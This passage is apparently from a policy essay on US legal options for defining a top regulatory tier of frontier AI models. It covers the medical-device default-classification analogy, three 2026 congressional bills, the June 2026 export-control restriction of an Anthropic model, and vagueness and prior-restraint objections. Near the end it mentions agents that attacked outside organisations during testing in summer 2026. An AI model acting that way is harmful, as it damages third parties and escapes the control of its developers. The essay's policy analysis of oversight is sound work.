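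This combines most of the advantages of the other methods. Developers have a number to plan with, and the Commission can correct it in both directions without rewriting the law. The criteria are broad enough to cover dangers the legislature did not foresee, but also to justify almost any decision, so the system depends on the Commission giving reasons that a court can examine. It works partly because designation brings only duties to evaluate and reduce risk. Under the model bill's top tier, which presumes that a model must stay off the market, developers would have far more reason to fight each designation in court.

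### Anything new starts in the strictest class

American medical-device law does not need to define the top class in advance. Since 1976, a new type of device has automatically started in class III, the strictest of three classes, where the manufacturer usually needs clinical evidence before selling it. The two main ways out of class III are to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, or to ask the Food and Drug Administration to reclassify it because less strict controls would be enough to make it safe. Once the agency reclassifies a device, other manufacturers can compare their own devices with it.

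An AI law could similarly put a model in the top tier by default if it is more capable than every cleared model, and keep it there until the agency moved it down. Legislators would then not have to guess which abilities will be dangerous. The model bill's drafters guessed three, and the first model that OpenAI rated Critical received that rating for an ability that was not among them. The default would also cover the months or years while an agency was writing its definition, a period that the model bill left uncertain.

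Placing novel systems in the strictest tier by default would be harder in AI than in medicine, because novelty is much more common in AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears around 3,000 devices a year as equivalent to older ones, and only a few dozen original devices go through its strictest review. Leading AI companies, however, intend nearly every major release to be more capable than the last. The FDA's target for a reclassification decision is 150 days, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other. At that speed, the default would work as a ban on new frontier models unless the AI agency could decide in weeks.

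The comparison route also lets small differences accumulate. If a model counts as equivalent when it is up to 10% more capable than the last one cleared, ten successive models could raise capability about 2.6-fold (1.1^10) without a full review. Something like this happened with metal-on-metal hip implants, one of the 20 device types that had escaped full review. The manufacturer DePuy sold an implant cleared by comparison with older designs, and recalled it in 2010 after surgeons had given it to about 93,000 people. A year later the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government, concluded that the comparison process could not establish that a device was safe.

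Both problems have partial solutions. The agency could define novelty by a few broad abilities, such as cyberattack, biology and AI research, so that a model that only writes better prose would not start in the top tier. It could also require every comparison to use a fixed reference model that it has fully tested, rather than the most recently cleared one. Since 2022, device manufacturers have been able to get a plan of future changes approved in advance, instead of applying again for each change. The same arrangement would suit AI models, which get frequent small updates. With these changes, the default would work well until a definition exists, but as a permanent rule it would probably overwhelm any agency of realistic size.

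### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). For the largest developers, the July text would have private verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The text did not list forbidden abilities, and each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence.

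Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, defended this arrangement in a statement that Capitol Releases collected. He argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", whereas a competitive market of accountable verifiers would. But developers choose whom to hire, and competition might favour whichever verifier has the easiest methods. The bill tried to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry and by revoking their licences if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent.

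Trahan has since revised the bill. Targeted News Service carried her announcement of an updated summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI. Neither the revision nor the two newer bills override stronger state laws.

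Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November and published the text as a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed before release | No general licence | Yes | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
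| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Licence conditions | Yes |
| Sponsors' parties | Democratic | Democratic | Both |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI require a stated amount of human oversight and "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would come close to the model bill's fifth test, but it would control what the company does and would not require a finding that the model is unable to do the research. CAISI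 would still need a way to measure growth in capabilities, so the argument between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity would matter in practice.

The sponsors want a law "built to adapt as the technology changes", as Rep. Sara Jacobs is quoted in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as assumed above, it would fall about fivefold in that time.

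### Emergency orders and the restriction of June 2026

An official with emergency powers can restrict a model without defining a tier, because the order itself identifies the model. In June 2026 the Trump administration used an export-control order to restrict one of Anthropic's models. No statute defined which models were too dangerous to release, and Congress had never voted on whether officials should decide this. According to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the president signed an executive order within days of the restriction that asked developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review.

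*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how officials who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months suddenly began to address them after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. The Trump administration might have had a written tier available by then if it had kept a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

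Export law lets the government act quickly. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item without first writing a public rule, and Congress has exempted most such decisions from the usual procedures and court review. The law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. Although the law was written for trade, it may therefore make it hard for a company with foreign customers and staff to sell or even use a restricted model at home.

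This approach was fast, and the administration could reasonably reply that it had no better law to use. But no other developer could tell whether its next model would be treated the same way, which is the complaint Americans for Responsible Innovation made about unspecified criteria. Anthropic also had no published standard to meet to have the restriction lifted. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as turning the administration's present practice into a formal licensing system.

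The July FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary issue limited emergency orders suspending the development, internal use or release of a model that posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could have renewed a final order only after a fresh finding. Each order had to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary had to justify it at a hearing. No federal official could have restricted a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. That restriction would have prevented a repeat of June's improvisation, at least if a court agreed that an export order rested on the same grounds. But because the orders were all temporary, suspending a model that stayed dangerous for two years would have taken about eight of them.

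Other legislators wanted similar powers. After the attack on Hugging Face, House members proposed a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe models along with a duty of care for developers, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make dangerous releases legally harder to block.

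An emergency power is useful alongside a defined tier because it can deal with a danger that the definition missed. But it is a poor replacement for the tier, because officials can act only after they notice the danger, and developers learn the standard only when they receive an order.

### Vagueness, delegation and prior restraint

American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. They are strictest about criminal laws, and the model bill carried long prison terms. Until the agency had written its definition, no developer could have known whether its system was extremely high-concern. But the duties specific to that tier would not have begun either, so nobody could have gone to prison for breaking them. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court also tolerated more vagueness in rules for businesses, which can ask a regulator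 what a rule means. That argument can defend a written rule with a procedure for questions, but not an official's decision to block a model without giving criteria.

Another objection is that Congress may not give its lawmaking power to an agency. The Supreme Court requires a statute to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. It has only twice struck down statutes for lacking one, both times in 1935, and in 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy programme under the same test. The five listed considerations give more guidance than many laws that have passed this test. Congress would still be safer if it named the harms the tier is meant to prevent, because the Court expects more guidance where an agency has more power, and few agencies could halt a whole industry's main product.

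Two newer decisions affect how Congress should write the delegation. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. A statute that creates an AI regulator and tells it to license models would supply that authority, but an old trade law might not. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court stopped deferring to agencies when a statute is ambiguous, but it accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency the task of defining a term. Section 9 of the model bill did this. It would be riskier to leave a phrase such as "unacceptably dangerous" undefined and hope that courts accept the agency's reading.

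Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, has raised the objection of prior restraint, which means stopping someone from publishing rather than punishing them afterwards. The First Amendment makes this very hard for the government to do. If a model or its answers count as speech, requiring a licence to release the model resembles requiring a licence to print a book. Export law has a close precedent. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, needed a licence to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision to hear the case again, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final ruling on whether the scheme was lawful.

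The government's best reply is that a frontier agent takes actions. Programmers could read Bernstein's code and discuss it, but nobody reads a model's billions of learned weights for their ideas, and a rule about breaking into networks does not depend on the ideas a model expresses. The reply is strong for an agent that a company runs as a service, weaker for a model whose weights a researcher publishes, and weakest for a rule against explaining something, such as how a pathogen spreads. The third of the five tests is therefore more vulnerable to the objection than the fourth.

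Procedure could matter as much as the definition of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go promptly to court and bear the burden of proof. The July FRONTIER Act's emergency orders came fairly close to this, since they set short time limits and put a burden on the Secretary. A clearance test that puts the burden on the developer, as most safety advocates want, would do badly if a court applied the same rule. The Court has been less demanding about licences that do not depend on the content of speech, but it still requires standards clear enough to guide the official and let a judge review the decision. Written criteria would thus reduce all three legal risks, which are hardest to defend against if the top tier has no definition.

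### When the duties should begin

A rule is easiest to apply at release, because the model is finished and the event is obvious, but that is too late for several dangers. The agents that attacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026 were still in testing, a thief can steal weights before release, and a company can automate its research with a model it never sells.

The July FRONTIER Act applied only some of its requirements before deployment, which it defined as making a model available to someone else, excluding sharing mainly for development or evaluation. The public report was due only at deployment. But large developers had to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and report catastrophic risks from that use. Emergency orders could also apply to a model still in development. Under the SAFE AI draft, government evaluators would test a model before the company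 deploys it, even internally.

Rules that apply from the start of training have to rely on forecasts. A regulator can ask a developer how much compute it plans to use, how secure its computers are and what it predicts the model will be able to do, and can refuse permission if the security is poor. The developer's duties could then grow as more information becomes available. It would register a large training run in advance, pause for tests when perplexity or a benchmark score crossed a set threshold, pass capability tests before internal use, and submit a safety case before release.

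The start of internal use is the hardest of these points to identify. Developers save versions of a model throughout training and test them, often with tools. A workable rule would be that internal use begins when a version first gets access to anything outside a sealed test environment, including the company's own code. Developers would object that a review at that point delays safety research along with other work, and that they produce new versions too often to apply for approval of each one. The agency could answer the second objection by approving a range of versions up to a stated level of ability.

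Astra shows how much it matters when the law's duties begin. If they had begun at release, OpenAI could have suspected a Critical rating, resumed its largest planned training run and confirmed the rating without having to tell a regulator.
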